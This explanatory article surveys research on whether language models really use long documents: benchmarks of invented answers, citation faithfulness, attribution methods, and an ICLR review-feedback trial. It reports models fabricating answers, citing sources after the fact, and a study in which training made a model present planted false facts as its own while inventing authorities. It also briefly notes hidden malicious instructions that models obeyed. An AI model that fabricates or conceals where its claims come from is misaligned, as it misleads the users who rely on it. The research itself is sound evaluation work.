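Roig wanted to know every answer in advance, so software first filled a database with made-up people, organisations and facts, then used fixed templates to turn it into documents. No language model wrote any of the text, and none of the facts existed anywhere else. Some questions needed one fact from one document, while others required counting, adding or comparing across many. A third group concerned people or things that appeared nowhere, or a detail that a particular document left out, so any specific answer was a fabrication.

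Each model answered questions about documents totaling 32,000 tokens, and also 128,000 and 200,000 tokens if it could handle them. Roig ran every test eight times at each of four temperatures, which control how much randomness the software uses when it picks the next token.

Here are six of the models, each at its best temperature for each measure. The second column gives the percentage of single-document questions the model answered correctly, and the other columns give the percentage of trick questions for which it invented an answer.

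| Model | Facts found, 32K | Invented, 32K | Invented, 128K | Invented, 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7 | 1.2 | 3.2 | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5 | 3.4 | 12.4 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7 | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2 | 49.5 | 56.7 | not tested |

The typical model invented an answer to about a quarter of the trick questions even at the shortest length. Roig tested eleven models at 200,000 tokens, and all of them invented answers to at least 10 percent of the questions. This partly reflects which models took the longest test, because only one of the five models that were below 10 percent at 128,000 tokens, Qwen3 Next, was among the eleven.

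Comparing each model with itself at different lengths is fairer. All eleven models invented more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000. The median rise was 9.6 percentage points, but GLM 4.6 was an outlier with a rise of more than 60 points.

As contexts got longer, accuracy fell most on questions that required joining information from several documents. At 32,000 tokens, the largest Qwen3 Coder model got 93 percent of both the single-document and the joining questions right. At 200,000 tokens, it got 82 percent of the single-document questions right and 61 percent of the joining questions. Longer contexts also contained more documents, which made the joins larger, and the study can't separate that effect from the effect of length.

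Roig's most useful result for comments is that models equally good at finding facts can differ greatly in how readily they invent them. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both found about 90 percent of the facts, but Llama invented answers to half the trick questions and GLM to one in thirty. A reviewing tool chosen for its score on needle tests could easily praise a control group the trial never had.

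The two abilities are more strongly correlated than Roig says. Across the 35 models at 32,000 tokens, the published scores have a correlation of about −0.7, so models that find more facts generally invent fewer. This is partly because some very small models are bad at both. Some models still depart from the pattern enough that a buyer would want both scores.

Temperature usually changed a given model's accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. Roig tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the experiments date from around Christmas 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the leading models of late 2026. The method of asking about things that aren't in the document can still be used to test those models.

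### Remembering instead of reading

A correct answer about a document doesn't show that the model read it if the model could have answered from memory. Roig's made-up documents address this problem, and *RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024) does too, with nearly 18,000 invented documents commissioned from human writers. Each document is about 1,000 words long and has five questions. One document is a news story about a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University.

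Monteiro and colleagues tested 18 models on RepLiQA and on TriviaQA, an older benchmark whose documents come from Wikipedia. Every model did better on TriviaQA, and Command R+ scored twice as high there. When the researchers withheld the documents from some of the models, scores on RepLiQA fell sharply, while scores on TriviaQA hardly changed and rose slightly for the GPT models.

The second experiment, which removes the document, is stronger evidence than the gap between the two benchmarks. That gap could have other causes. The score counts how many words of the reference answer appear in the model's answer, and RepLiQA's reference answers are often whole phrases, so a model can lose points by wording them differently. Removing the document leaves the questions and reference answers unchanged, so wording can't explain the resulting drop in score.

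About a fifth of RepLiQA's questions have no answer in the document, because the question writers saw only an automatic summary and sometimes asked about things the full text didn't cover. Models were supposed to reply "unanswerable" to these questions. They did so more often with the document than without it, which fits the results of the removal tests.

Invented documents are a reliable test only until models train on them. Monteiro and colleagues released RepLiQA in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025 to delay that. All five have now been public for well over a year, so a new model's high score could again come from memory. Roig's software avoids this by generating fresh documents whenever a tester wants them.

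Another way to separate reading from memory is to change a fact in the document that the model probably already knows. Suppose a researcher edits a history of space flight so that the first Moon landing takes place in 1971, then asks for the year. A model that answers 1971 must have used the document, but one that answers 1969 may have either ignored it or read it and corrected the mistake. If the model is asked to comment on the document, the best response gives both dates and points out the conflict, which requires both reading and prior knowledge. The rate at which a model follows an altered document therefore measures its use of the document, but a higher rate doesn't always mean a better reviewer.

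Small alterations to a text may also fail to stop a model from relying on memory. Some benchmark builders swapped the names of the main characters in famous novels to prevent this. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo identified both the original novels and the changed names when shown extracts from the altered versions.

A phrase such as "according to the report" suggests that a model is reading the document, but Sutradhar and Roger (2026) show in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* that training can remove this clue. They put false facts in a labelled field of the prompt and asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, questions that depended on them. When the model went along with a false fact before this training, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt.

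They then trained the model on documents about thousands of other false facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. On simple questions about facts it hadn't trained on, the share of answers that relied on the false fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9 to 86 percent. In some answers the model invented supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as out of date. No one has reported training reviewing tools this way on purpose. But the result means that a model can take a statement entirely from the context and present it in its own voice, so the absence of "according to the report" is no evidence that the model was remembering.

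### Judging claims about a whole book

Karpinska and colleagues wanted a test that required a model to understand a whole book it couldn't have memorised. They asked people who had read recent novels to write pairs of statements about them, one true and one false, that differed in a single point. The resulting benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, all but four of them published in 2023 or 2024. The books average 127,000 tokens.

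One pair of statements on the NoCha website concerns the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. In the true statement, a skilled character can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and in the false one, she can. She can't because the "key" is actually a cure for a poison. A reader has to connect the object with what the book later reveals about it, and the two statements sound equally plausible to anyone who hasn't read that far.

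The model receives the whole book with one statement at a time, and gets credit only if it judges both statements in a pair correctly. Because each pair has one true and one false statement, a model that always answers "true" would judge half the statements correctly but score zero on pairs. Random guessing would score 25 percent on average.

GPT-4o scored highest on NoCha, at 55.8 percent. None of the open-weight models did better than random guessing. Human readers agreed with the answer key on 97.4 percent of single statements, which would be about 95 percent of pairs if their mistakes were independent. GPT-4 Turbo scored 40.2 percent on NoCha, while an earlier version scored 100 percent on the basic needle test at 128,000 tokens and 81.2 percent on RULER.

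Karpinska and colleagues had readers classify 121 of the pairs by how much of the book was needed to check them. One or two sentences were enough for 12 percent, a longer passage was enough for 40 percent, and 48 percent required reasoning over the whole book. The closed models averaged 59.8 percent on the pairs that needed a sentence or two and 41.6 percent on those that needed the whole book. The first figure is surprisingly low, given perfect scores on needle tests. Karpinska and colleagues point out that a needle usually has nothing to do with the text around it, which makes it stand out.

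They also tried giving GPT-4o only the 50 passages that best matched each statement, which never made up more than 39 percent of a book. On the pairs that all the closed models had attempted, it scored 51 percent with these passages and 58 percent with the whole book. Chance would give 25 percent, so GPT-4o kept nearly four-fifths of its margin over chance without most of the text. This was possible because the search software could use the statement as its query.

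The models had to explain each true-or-false verdict before giving it, and the explanations were often wrong even when the verdict was right. A comment is much more like an explanation than a verdict, so a benchmark that scores only verdicts could overrate the comments a model would write about the same book.

These results are for models from mid-2024, and the needle tests show how much has changed since. Later benchmarks include a wider range of questions about stories. According to Epoch AI, Fiction.liveBench has 36 questions about 30 stories, and the answers depend on the order of events and on what each character knows. *Too Long, Didn't Model*, by Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, tests whether models can reliably summarise a novel's plot and describe the world it takes place in. Summarising a plot is open-ended, so it resembles commenting on a document more than checking someone else's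 statement does.

### Noticing what is missing

Some of the most valuable comments point out things a document should contain but doesn't. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests the simplest form of noticing such omissions. A model receives an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and must list the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, and the originals averaged only 2,700 tokens.

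The answers were scored by F1 because recall alone is easy to cheat. If 10 of 100 lines are missing, a model that copies out the entire original has perfect recall but only 10 percent precision, which gives it an F1 of about 18 percent.

Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning had the highest average score of the 14 models, 71.2. It scored 95.4 on number sequences and 87.3 on poems, but only 30.9 on code. No model scored above 40 on code, where overlooking a deletion could matter a great deal.

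To test whether the models struggled with deletions in particular, Fu and colleagues inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems and code at the same rate, instead of deleting lines, and asked three of the models to list the insertions. The models' F1 scores were about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. The same three models had scored between 30.2 and 73.5 on deletions in poems.

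Fu and colleagues base their explanation on attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A model can attend to the tokens of an inserted line, but a deletion leaves no tokens at the gap, only two neighbouring lines that look normal. They tested this idea by putting the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and that of Llama 4 Maverick from 40.2 to 62.1.

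That result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where every gap is, which would make the task easier for a person too. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that part of the difficulty is losing their place in the text. Perhaps this is because a model can copy out several consecutive missing lines as one block, but has to keep stopping and starting when the missing lines are isolated.

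A short program can compare two texts and list every missing line, so an agent that can run code should pass this test. An ordinary reviewer has a harder task because it has no intact original to compare with. To notice that the knee-pain report omits how patients were assigned to the tablet or the placebo, the reviewer has to know that trial reports normally include this. Then it has to check all 30 pages, because a single sentence anywhere in them could supply the explanation.

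Missing material is therefore the hardest thing to comment on properly, yet claiming that something is missing is one of the easiest comments to make without reading the document. Litvak's study included deletions that every system missed, and ChatGPT's mistaken complaints in the Sheffield study are examples of comments that can be made without reading.

### From answering to commenting

A model answering a question about a report can use the question as a guide to what to look for. For example, "How many patients taking the tablet left the trial early?" specifies the group and the event, so a model that finds the table on page 22 can answer "58". A model asked to comment on the report has to decide, without such a guide, which of several hundred facts deserve attention, look for problems that nobody has mentioned, and fit the result into a page or so. A model that can answer any question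 about page 22 could therefore still write a comment that uses only page 1.

Studies of reviewing suggest that this gap is large. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents often did not read files that would have fitted in their context windows. Zubeldia planted errors in papers, and Claude Opus 4.7 found far more of them in the same papers when it had detailed instructions on what to check.

A researcher could measure the gap on a single document by combining the two kinds of test. She might pick 20 facts from the body of the knee-pain report that an expert would want a reviewer to weigh, have the model write its comment, and then ask it a question about each fact.

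| | Uses the fact in its comment | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question correctly | 3 | 15 |
| Answers it wrongly | 0 | 2 |

In this invented result, the model answers 90 percent of the questions correctly, but its comment uses only 15 percent of the facts that matter. A model that read long documents better could gain at most two more correct answers. The comments could improve by using the 15 facts in the top right, which the model got right but left out of its comment. No long-reading benchmark would reveal these omissions. Even a good review leaves some facts out, so the expert would have to mark the few that every competent review must include.

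The model has to write its comment before it is asked questions about the document. If it is first asked how many patients left the trial, it learns that dropouts matter and would probably mention them in its comment.

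## Tracing a comment back to passages in the document

A model that can answer questions about a report may still have used little of it when writing a comment. To find out where a comment came from, a reader can start by asking the model further questions and requesting quotations and page numbers.

### Checks anyone can run

A reader can ask the model to back each point with a word-for-word quotation, then search the document for it. If the search finds nothing, the model has invented or garbled the words, unless hyphens or line breaks in a PDF are hiding a genuine match. The search takes seconds and requires no expertise. It would have exposed the "telepathic squirrel" that Gemini reported in the study by Parekh and colleagues. Some debate experiments use the same check to mark quotations as verified.

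A genuine quotation shows that the model had that sentence in its context or, for a well-known text, in memory. A model that received only the abstract of the knee-pain report could still quote the report accurately ten times. A model can also attach a genuine quotation to a point that the quotation doesn't support. For example, it might call the analysis thorough and quote the sentence on page 9 about analysing only the patients who finished. It helps to note which pages the quotations come from and to read each one next to the point it is meant to support.

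Checking a cited page takes longer because someone has to judge whether the page supports the claim. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) reports a manual check of 234 answers from a system built on Vicuna-13B, a small early model. Only 44.4 percent cited evidence that supported the answer. Another 24.8 percent cited evidence that supported only part of it, 12.0 percent cited something irrelevant, and 10.7 percent cited evidence that contradicted it. Partial support was the most common fault, and it is probably the easiest to miss when skimming.

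A model can pass this check by citing only simple facts. A comment such as "The trial had 240 patients (page 4)" may be correct and still contribute nothing to a review. Checking citations also can't reveal what the model left out.

Follow-up questions can test whether the model read the parts that its comment didn't mention. If the comment on the knee-pain report ignores the dropouts, the reader might ask how many patients left the placebo group. Questions about exact numbers work best, since a model could guess that the trial was randomised without reading the report. It also helps to include a trick question like Roig's, such as how patients did on a double dose that the trial never tested.

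A correct answer shows that the model can access the passage now, but it may not have used the passage when it wrote the comment. An agent may open the file only after receiving the question. When a document is too long for the context, the software can use the question to search for the right page. Wrong answers to several easy questions are better evidence, because they suggest that part of the document never reached the model.

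### Correct and faithful citations

Suppose a model's comment on the knee-pain report says that placebo responses in pain trials are often large, and cites page 3, which makes the same point. The citation would look the same whether the model learned this from page 3 or had learned it earlier and then looked for a page that agreed.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish these cases. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make the statement. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then finds a source to fit. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that software searches for relevant passages and puts them in the model's context.)

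Researchers had Command R+, a model trained to answer questions with citations, answer questions using five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a few words from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked again. Without any facts around them, those words give the model no good reason to cite that passage.

When an answer repeated the copied words, the model cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time if the passage was a random one, 57 percent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent if the model had already cited it for something else.

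The original experiment had no control run without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with one on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The control matters most for passages the model had already cited. The model cited all of them again when nothing was added, so the 55 percent from the original study is hard to interpret.

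For relevant but uncited passages, Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence. The added words produced such a citation in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and in 3 percent on a set drawn from other web pages. Three versions of the model that developers had trained with rewards for correct answers did no better.

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article on Ledger was still in its context. Someone checking the citation would find the right words there and might accept it.

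This shows that a citation can follow matching words, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have used the article on Ledger and then carelessly cited a passage with matching words. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage did contain the words, so citing it could count as following instructions. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) supports the idea of careless matching. It traces the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that control whether it adds a citation and finds that they rely heavily on shallow cues such as matching names.

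Abbas, Zia and Windridge (*Cited but Unused*, 2026) used the same kind of edit as in the Moon landing example to find out where the answer itself came from. They picked a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They counted a claim as coming from memory if the model repeated the old value, and from the passages if it gave the new one.

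Across six small open-weight models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory still had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. An early version of the test left the old dates in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of claims from memory.

The rate also depended on the size of the edit. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6 percent when a date was moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3 percent when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. A model may therefore rely on a passage until an edit makes it implausible, and only then fall back on memory. These rates come from altered passages, so we can't use them to determine exactly how often models ignore unaltered ones.

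Abbas and colleagues also tried software that judges whether a passage supports a claim, but it separated remembered claims from the rest no better than guessing. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. In this experiment, though, the cited passages disagreed with the remembered answers because the researchers had changed the dates. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed date for none of the 35 remembered claims, but for 96.5 percent of the cited claims that came from the passages. Searching for the date would have separated the two almost perfectly, so the software was also bad at noticing wrong dates. In an unedited document, the passage usually agrees with what the model remembers, and then checking for support can't distinguish the two kinds of claim.

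### Right answers with wrong sources

Newer models still often cite the wrong place. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs averaging 40.6 pages. The models received images of the pages and had to support each statement with the coordinates of a box around the evidence.

A model judge marked each answer out of five. A question counted towards the strict score only if the answer earned at least four and its evidence passed. The evidence passed if the boxes matched at least 60 percent of the essential items or the judge rated their relevance at least four out of five.

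| Model | Average answer mark (out of 100) | Questions passing the strict test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

The two columns use different scales, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of correct answers with wrong sources. A follow-up, *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), directly calculates the fraction of correct answers that fail to cite proper evidence. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus answered about equally well, but Gemini passed the strict test more than four times as often.

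Ma and colleagues found that slightly misplaced boxes accounted for only 1 to 5 percent of failures, while boxes on the wrong page or the wrong item accounted for 35 to 52 percent. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources*, the Gemini 3 models found the right page more than 87 percent of the time, compared with just under 58 percent for Qwen3-VL-235B.

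CiteVQA tests whether citations are correct, not whether they are faithful. A wrong citation misdirects the reader, but it doesn't prove that the model skipped the right page, because the model could have read the right table, used it, and then given the wrong location. The model is less likely to have guessed from memory, since Ma and colleagues discarded every question that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without the document, although other models may have known more.

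### Removing sentences and fitting a model

Instead of asking the model for its sources, a researcher can delete parts of the document and measure the effect. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for one statement at a time. Their software deletes a random half or so of the sentences in the document and calculates how probable the original statement now is. It doesn't write a new comment. After repeating this with different random deletions, it fits a linear model:

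log-odds of the statement = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_d s_d

Here sᵢ is 1 if sentence i is kept and 0 if it is deleted, wᵢ estimates how much sentence i contributes, and b is the log-odds when every sentence is deleted. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which can take any value, so they suit a linear model better than probabilities do. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero, which is appropriate because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

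Suppose a shortened knee-pain report has four sentences:

- A: The trial compared a tablet with a placebo in 240 patients.
- B: The analysis included only patients who finished.
- C: Of the 120 patients taking the tablet, 58 left early.
- D: An ethics board approved the trial.

The comment is "The analysis leaves out nearly half of the patients who took the tablet." The probabilities below are invented, and real ones for a whole sentence are usually much smaller.

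| Sentences kept | Probability of the comment | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | −6 |
| A, D | 0.25% | −6 |
| B, D | 1.8% | −4 |
| A, B | 1.8% | −4 |
| C, D | 11.9% | −2 |
| A, C | 11.9% | −2 |
| B, C | 50% | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | 50% | 0 |

These eight versions are balanced, so each weight is simply the average log-odds with the sentence minus the average without it. With C, the average is −1, and without it, −5, so C has a weight of 4. The same calculation gives B a weight of 2, and A and D weights of 0. The comment depends mainly on the dropouts and partly on how the researchers analysed the data, as it should. (LASSO would shrink the weights slightly.)

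Suppose D is instead a second statement of the fact in C: "In the tablet group, 58 of 120 patients did not finish." Either C or D is enough to support the comment, so the log-odds rise by 4 if at least one of them remains. Running the same eight versions now gives C and D a weight of 2 each. The comment depends on the dropouts as much as before, but C looks only half as important as it did, and no more important than B.

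With more copies, the weights shrink quickly. If five sentences state the number of dropouts, deleting one of them matters only when the other four are also gone, which happens in 1 of 16 random versions. Each copy has a weight of 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25, which LASSO might shrink to zero. Deleting one sentence at a time from the full report is worse, since it gives every copy a weight of exactly zero even if the number is stated only twice. This is a serious problem for tracing comments on research papers, which often state their main results in the abstract, the results section, a table and the conclusion.

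Cohen-Wang and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest checking the linear model's predictions on a few deletions that it wasn't fitted to. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) shows how repetition can also distort a test set. The procedure it examines masks one part of a page at a time and discards questions with ambiguous results. This kept 68 percent of questions whose fact appeared once on the page, but only 37 percent of those whose fact was repeated. Ma and colleagues filtered CiteVQA in a similar way, dropping any question if the answer stayed correct whichever single item was masked.

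ContextCite can also miss a passage's influence on a sentence when that influence comes through an earlier sentence in the comment. Suppose a model uses a table in the document to write that 58 of 120 patients left, then adds, "This is nearly half." The software keeps the first sentence in place when it calculates the probability of the second, so deleting the table may have little effect on that probability. Deleting sentences from the document can also change the meaning of what remains, for example by leaving "they" to refer to the wrong group.

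Despite these limits, ContextCite worked well on the tasks its developers tried. With 32 random deletions, it matched or beat four simpler methods on question answering and news summaries. The researchers compared methods by deleting the sentences each one ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of the response fell. They also hid malicious instructions in documents, and ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95 percent of the time when the model had obeyed it. But it is easy to trace a response controlled by a single instruction, and much harder to trace a comment that weighs several passages.

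*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the probabilities of possible next tokens shift when a sentence is removed, which avoids the need to fit a linear model. SelfCite bases a training reward on the effect of removing sentences.

### Telling memory from reading

Finding influential sentences is a different task from determining whether a claim came from the document at all. Abbas and colleagues tested several methods for the latter using AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen remembered claim above a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

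On claims by Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite scored 0.51 and removing one passage at a time scored 0.54. Comparing the probability of the whole sentence with and without the passages scored 0.60. The best method scored 0.78 by measuring how much the passages changed the model's uncertainty at just the disputed date.

That method had an advantage because the researchers knew which date to check. A version that lacked this knowledge and checked every number in the answer scored 0.67. All these figures rest on just 35 remembered claims, and ContextCite wasn't designed for this purpose.

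The more basic difficulty is that a model can use the document even for a fact it could produce without it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. The uncertainty measure mostly detects whether the model could already produce the value, and its score fell to 0.65 among these 220 claims. Removal tests on comments have the same weakness.

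### Signals inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can look for signs that it is using the document as it writes a comment, starting with attention. Each layer contains many attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens. A head that puts most of its weight on tokens from page 22 is drawing mainly on what the model computed at those tokens.

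Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare attention to the document with attention to the model's own output so far:

lookback ratio = average weight per document token ÷ (average weight per document token + average weight per output token)

Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens and the model has written 100. If an attention head puts 60 percent of its weight on the document and the rest on the model's own text, the average weight per token is 0.0006 for the document and 0.004 for the model's text, and the ratio is 0.0006 ÷ 0.0046, or 0.13. With a 20,000-token report and the same 60 percent, the ratio would be below 0.01. The ratio therefore depends on length as well as attention, and a detector trained on short texts might not work on long ones.

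Chuang and colleagues calculated the ratio for all 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, and used labels from GPT-4o to train a simple classifier to recognise statements that the source didn't support. The classifier's AUROC was 0.91 on question answering and 0.89 on summaries when it was trained and tested on the same task. It was 0.82 to 0.85 when the classifier was trained on one task and tested on the other.

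Those scores apply only when someone has already marked which words to check. When the classifier had to scan the text in blocks of eight tokens, its score on an unfamiliar task fell to 0.66. This is closer to checking a new comment, where nobody knows which phrase might be invented. The classifier would also pass a true statement made from memory if the document happened to support it, because it detects unsupported statements. Researchers still use the ratio, for example in *LEMON* (2026), which presents a monitor for newly released models.

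Some attention heads specialise in finding information. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for them using tests that hide a short passage, the needle, in a long text. They counted how often a head put its greatest weight on a token in the needle just as the model wrote that same token. Only 3 to 6 percent of heads, which they call retrieval heads, did this for at least a tenth of the needle.

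With their top 50 retrieval heads switched off, about 5 percent of the total, all the models scored below 50 percent on the needle test. Switching off 50 random heads had much less effect. In one test, the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. Without its retrieval heads, the model fluently recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

This is good evidence that models need these heads to copy facts from a long text. But comments rarely copy the text, and *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that scoring heads by copying can miss heads involved in paraphrasing or reasoning. A reviewer needs that kind of reasoning to connect page 9 with page 22.

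Attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage influenced the comment. An attention weight shows where a head takes information from, but later calculations may ignore that information. A token in the middle of a document also carries information from earlier tokens, so attention to one sentence may bring in the content of another. In the needle tests, Wu and colleagues saw retrieval heads active on the wrong passage when the model gave a wrong answer. A model might also attend to a page only for a citation to support a point it would have made anyway.

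Experiments that delete text confirm that raw attention is an unreliable guide to which passages a model used. Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged attention over all heads and compared the result with the effect of removing sentences. Averaged attention worked nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports better results from AT2, a method that learns how to use the attention weights instead of averaging them.

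Another approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers each layer computes. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built training examples from Wikipedia in which the model could get a name from only one source, either its memory or the passage. They first tested whether the model could supply the name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to remember it, and otherwise they left the name in for the model to read.

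The best probes scored 0.96 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for remembered and read answers. Classifiers given only the wording of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains some but not most of the success. On two other sets of questions, a simple probe was right 92 to 99 percent of the time.

Scores were lower on harder cases. When a passage contradicted the model's prior knowledge, the probe scored 0.77 to 0.81. In another test, the researchers gave the model questions it could answer from memory and inserted the answer into an unrelated passage. The simple probe scored 0.72, and a more complex one scored 0.54, close to guessing.

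When the passage and memory both supplied the answer, the probe attributed 87.1 percent of answers to the passage. The correct figure is unknown, because the answer would be the same whichever source the model used. This case matters for comments on published work, which a model may both remember and have in front of it. Brink and colleagues also say that their method works less well when an answer has no clear name or phrase to examine. A comment such as "The authors should explain the dropouts" has no such phrase, and no one in these studies has shown that a probe can trace one like it.

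### Costs and access

The methods that rely most on a model's internals are the hardest for an outsider to use. Even ContextCite, which doesn't read the model's hidden states, needs the probability that the model assigns to a text the tester chooses.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for quotations | The comment and document | Seconds | The words are in the document |
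| Read the cited pages | The comment and document | Minutes per citation | The page supports the claim |
| Ask follow-up questions | Ordinary chat | One short reply each | The model can reach the passage now |
| Edit a passage and ask again | Ordinary chat | Several new comments per version | The comment responds to the passage |
| Delete sentences at random (ContextCite) | Probability of a chosen text | About 32 times the original response | Deleting these sentences makes the comment less likely |
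| Measure attention (AT2) | Attention weights or hidden states | Less than one run, after training | These passages probably influenced the comment |
| Train a probe | Hidden states | One run, plus training for each model | The model's state resembles reading or remembering |

ContextCite's 32 runs can happen at the same time, and the same runs can be reused for every other statement in the comment. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that models available only through a company's interface typically reveal neither their attention weights nor the probabilities that removal methods need. Outside users therefore can't apply the last three methods to most leading models. They could run them on an open-weight model with the same document and comment, but the result would show what influences that model, which may differ from what influenced the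 model that wrote the comment.

An outsider can still use a cruder version of removal by asking for new comments. Suppose 14 of 20 comments on the knee-pain report object to the dropouts. The tester deletes the table on page 22, along with every other mention of how many patients left, and asks for 20 new comments. If only 2 now raise the objection, most of the original 14 depended on those passages. Testing one objection this way takes 40 comments, but the method works on any model that accepts a document, and it allows for repeated facts because the tester removes every copy.

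## Studies of AI reviewing in real use

Peer review, in which researchers comment on each other's papers before publication, is the largest natural source of evidence about comments on long documents. Big conferences receive thousands of papers. Several people comment on each paper independently, and its authors know better than anyone what it says. ICLR received 11,603 submissions in 2025, with about four reviews each.

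An author can spot a comment that misquotes a table or asks for something already in the appendix, but can't see how the reviewer arrived at it. The researchers who wrote the knee-pain report would probably call a comment about dropouts perceptive even if it was a lucky guess. Authors' ratings can show whether comments are useful, what people prefer and which faults recur, but not whether a comment depends on the text. To test that, somebody has to change the text, and conference organisers can hardly plant errors in live submissions.

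### Asking reviewers to be specific

At ICLR 2025, a model commented on the human reviews instead of the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, describe software that checked each review for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, then sent the reviewer suggestions for improving it. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the study in 2026 as *A large-scale randomized study of large language model feedback in peer review*.

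Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. The feedback appeared about an hour after the reviewer submitted a review, as a note hidden from the authors and the other reviewers, and the reviewer could ignore it.

Five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, produced the feedback. Two drafted it separately, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed errors and nitpicking, and a fifth put the result into a standard layout. A model then ran four tests to check that the feedback was constructive, addressed the reviewer, added something to what the reviewer had written, and had the right format. If the feedback failed, the software started over, and after a second failure it sent nothing. None of the four tests compared the feedback with the paper, and checking accuracy was left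 to the fourth copy.

Of the 18,946 reviewers who got feedback, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent of the control group. This comparison leaves out 3,521 reviews that the researchers selected for feedback but that got none, mostly because the software found nothing to improve. Even if none of those reviewers had revised their reviews, the rate for everyone selected would still be 22.4 percent, so the feedback did prompt revisions.

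It is harder to say whether the reviews got better. Reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of 21 words, and control reviews by 7. Authors' replies to the selected reviewers were 6 percent longer, and those reviewers wrote slightly longer answers in turn. Acceptance rates hardly differed (32.3 and 30.8 percent, which could be chance). Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. But those 100 reviews came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60 percent of the suggestions, and nearly three-quarters of the reviewers who got feedback revised nothing.

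Some of the revisions that Thakkar and colleagues print also show that a comment can become more specific without the reviewer going back to the paper. One reviewer had complained that a paper on "visual memory" covered only classification. The software offered two sample questions about adapting the visual memory approach to other tasks. The reviewer pasted both into the review word for word, so the revised comment's mention of the paper's method came from the software.

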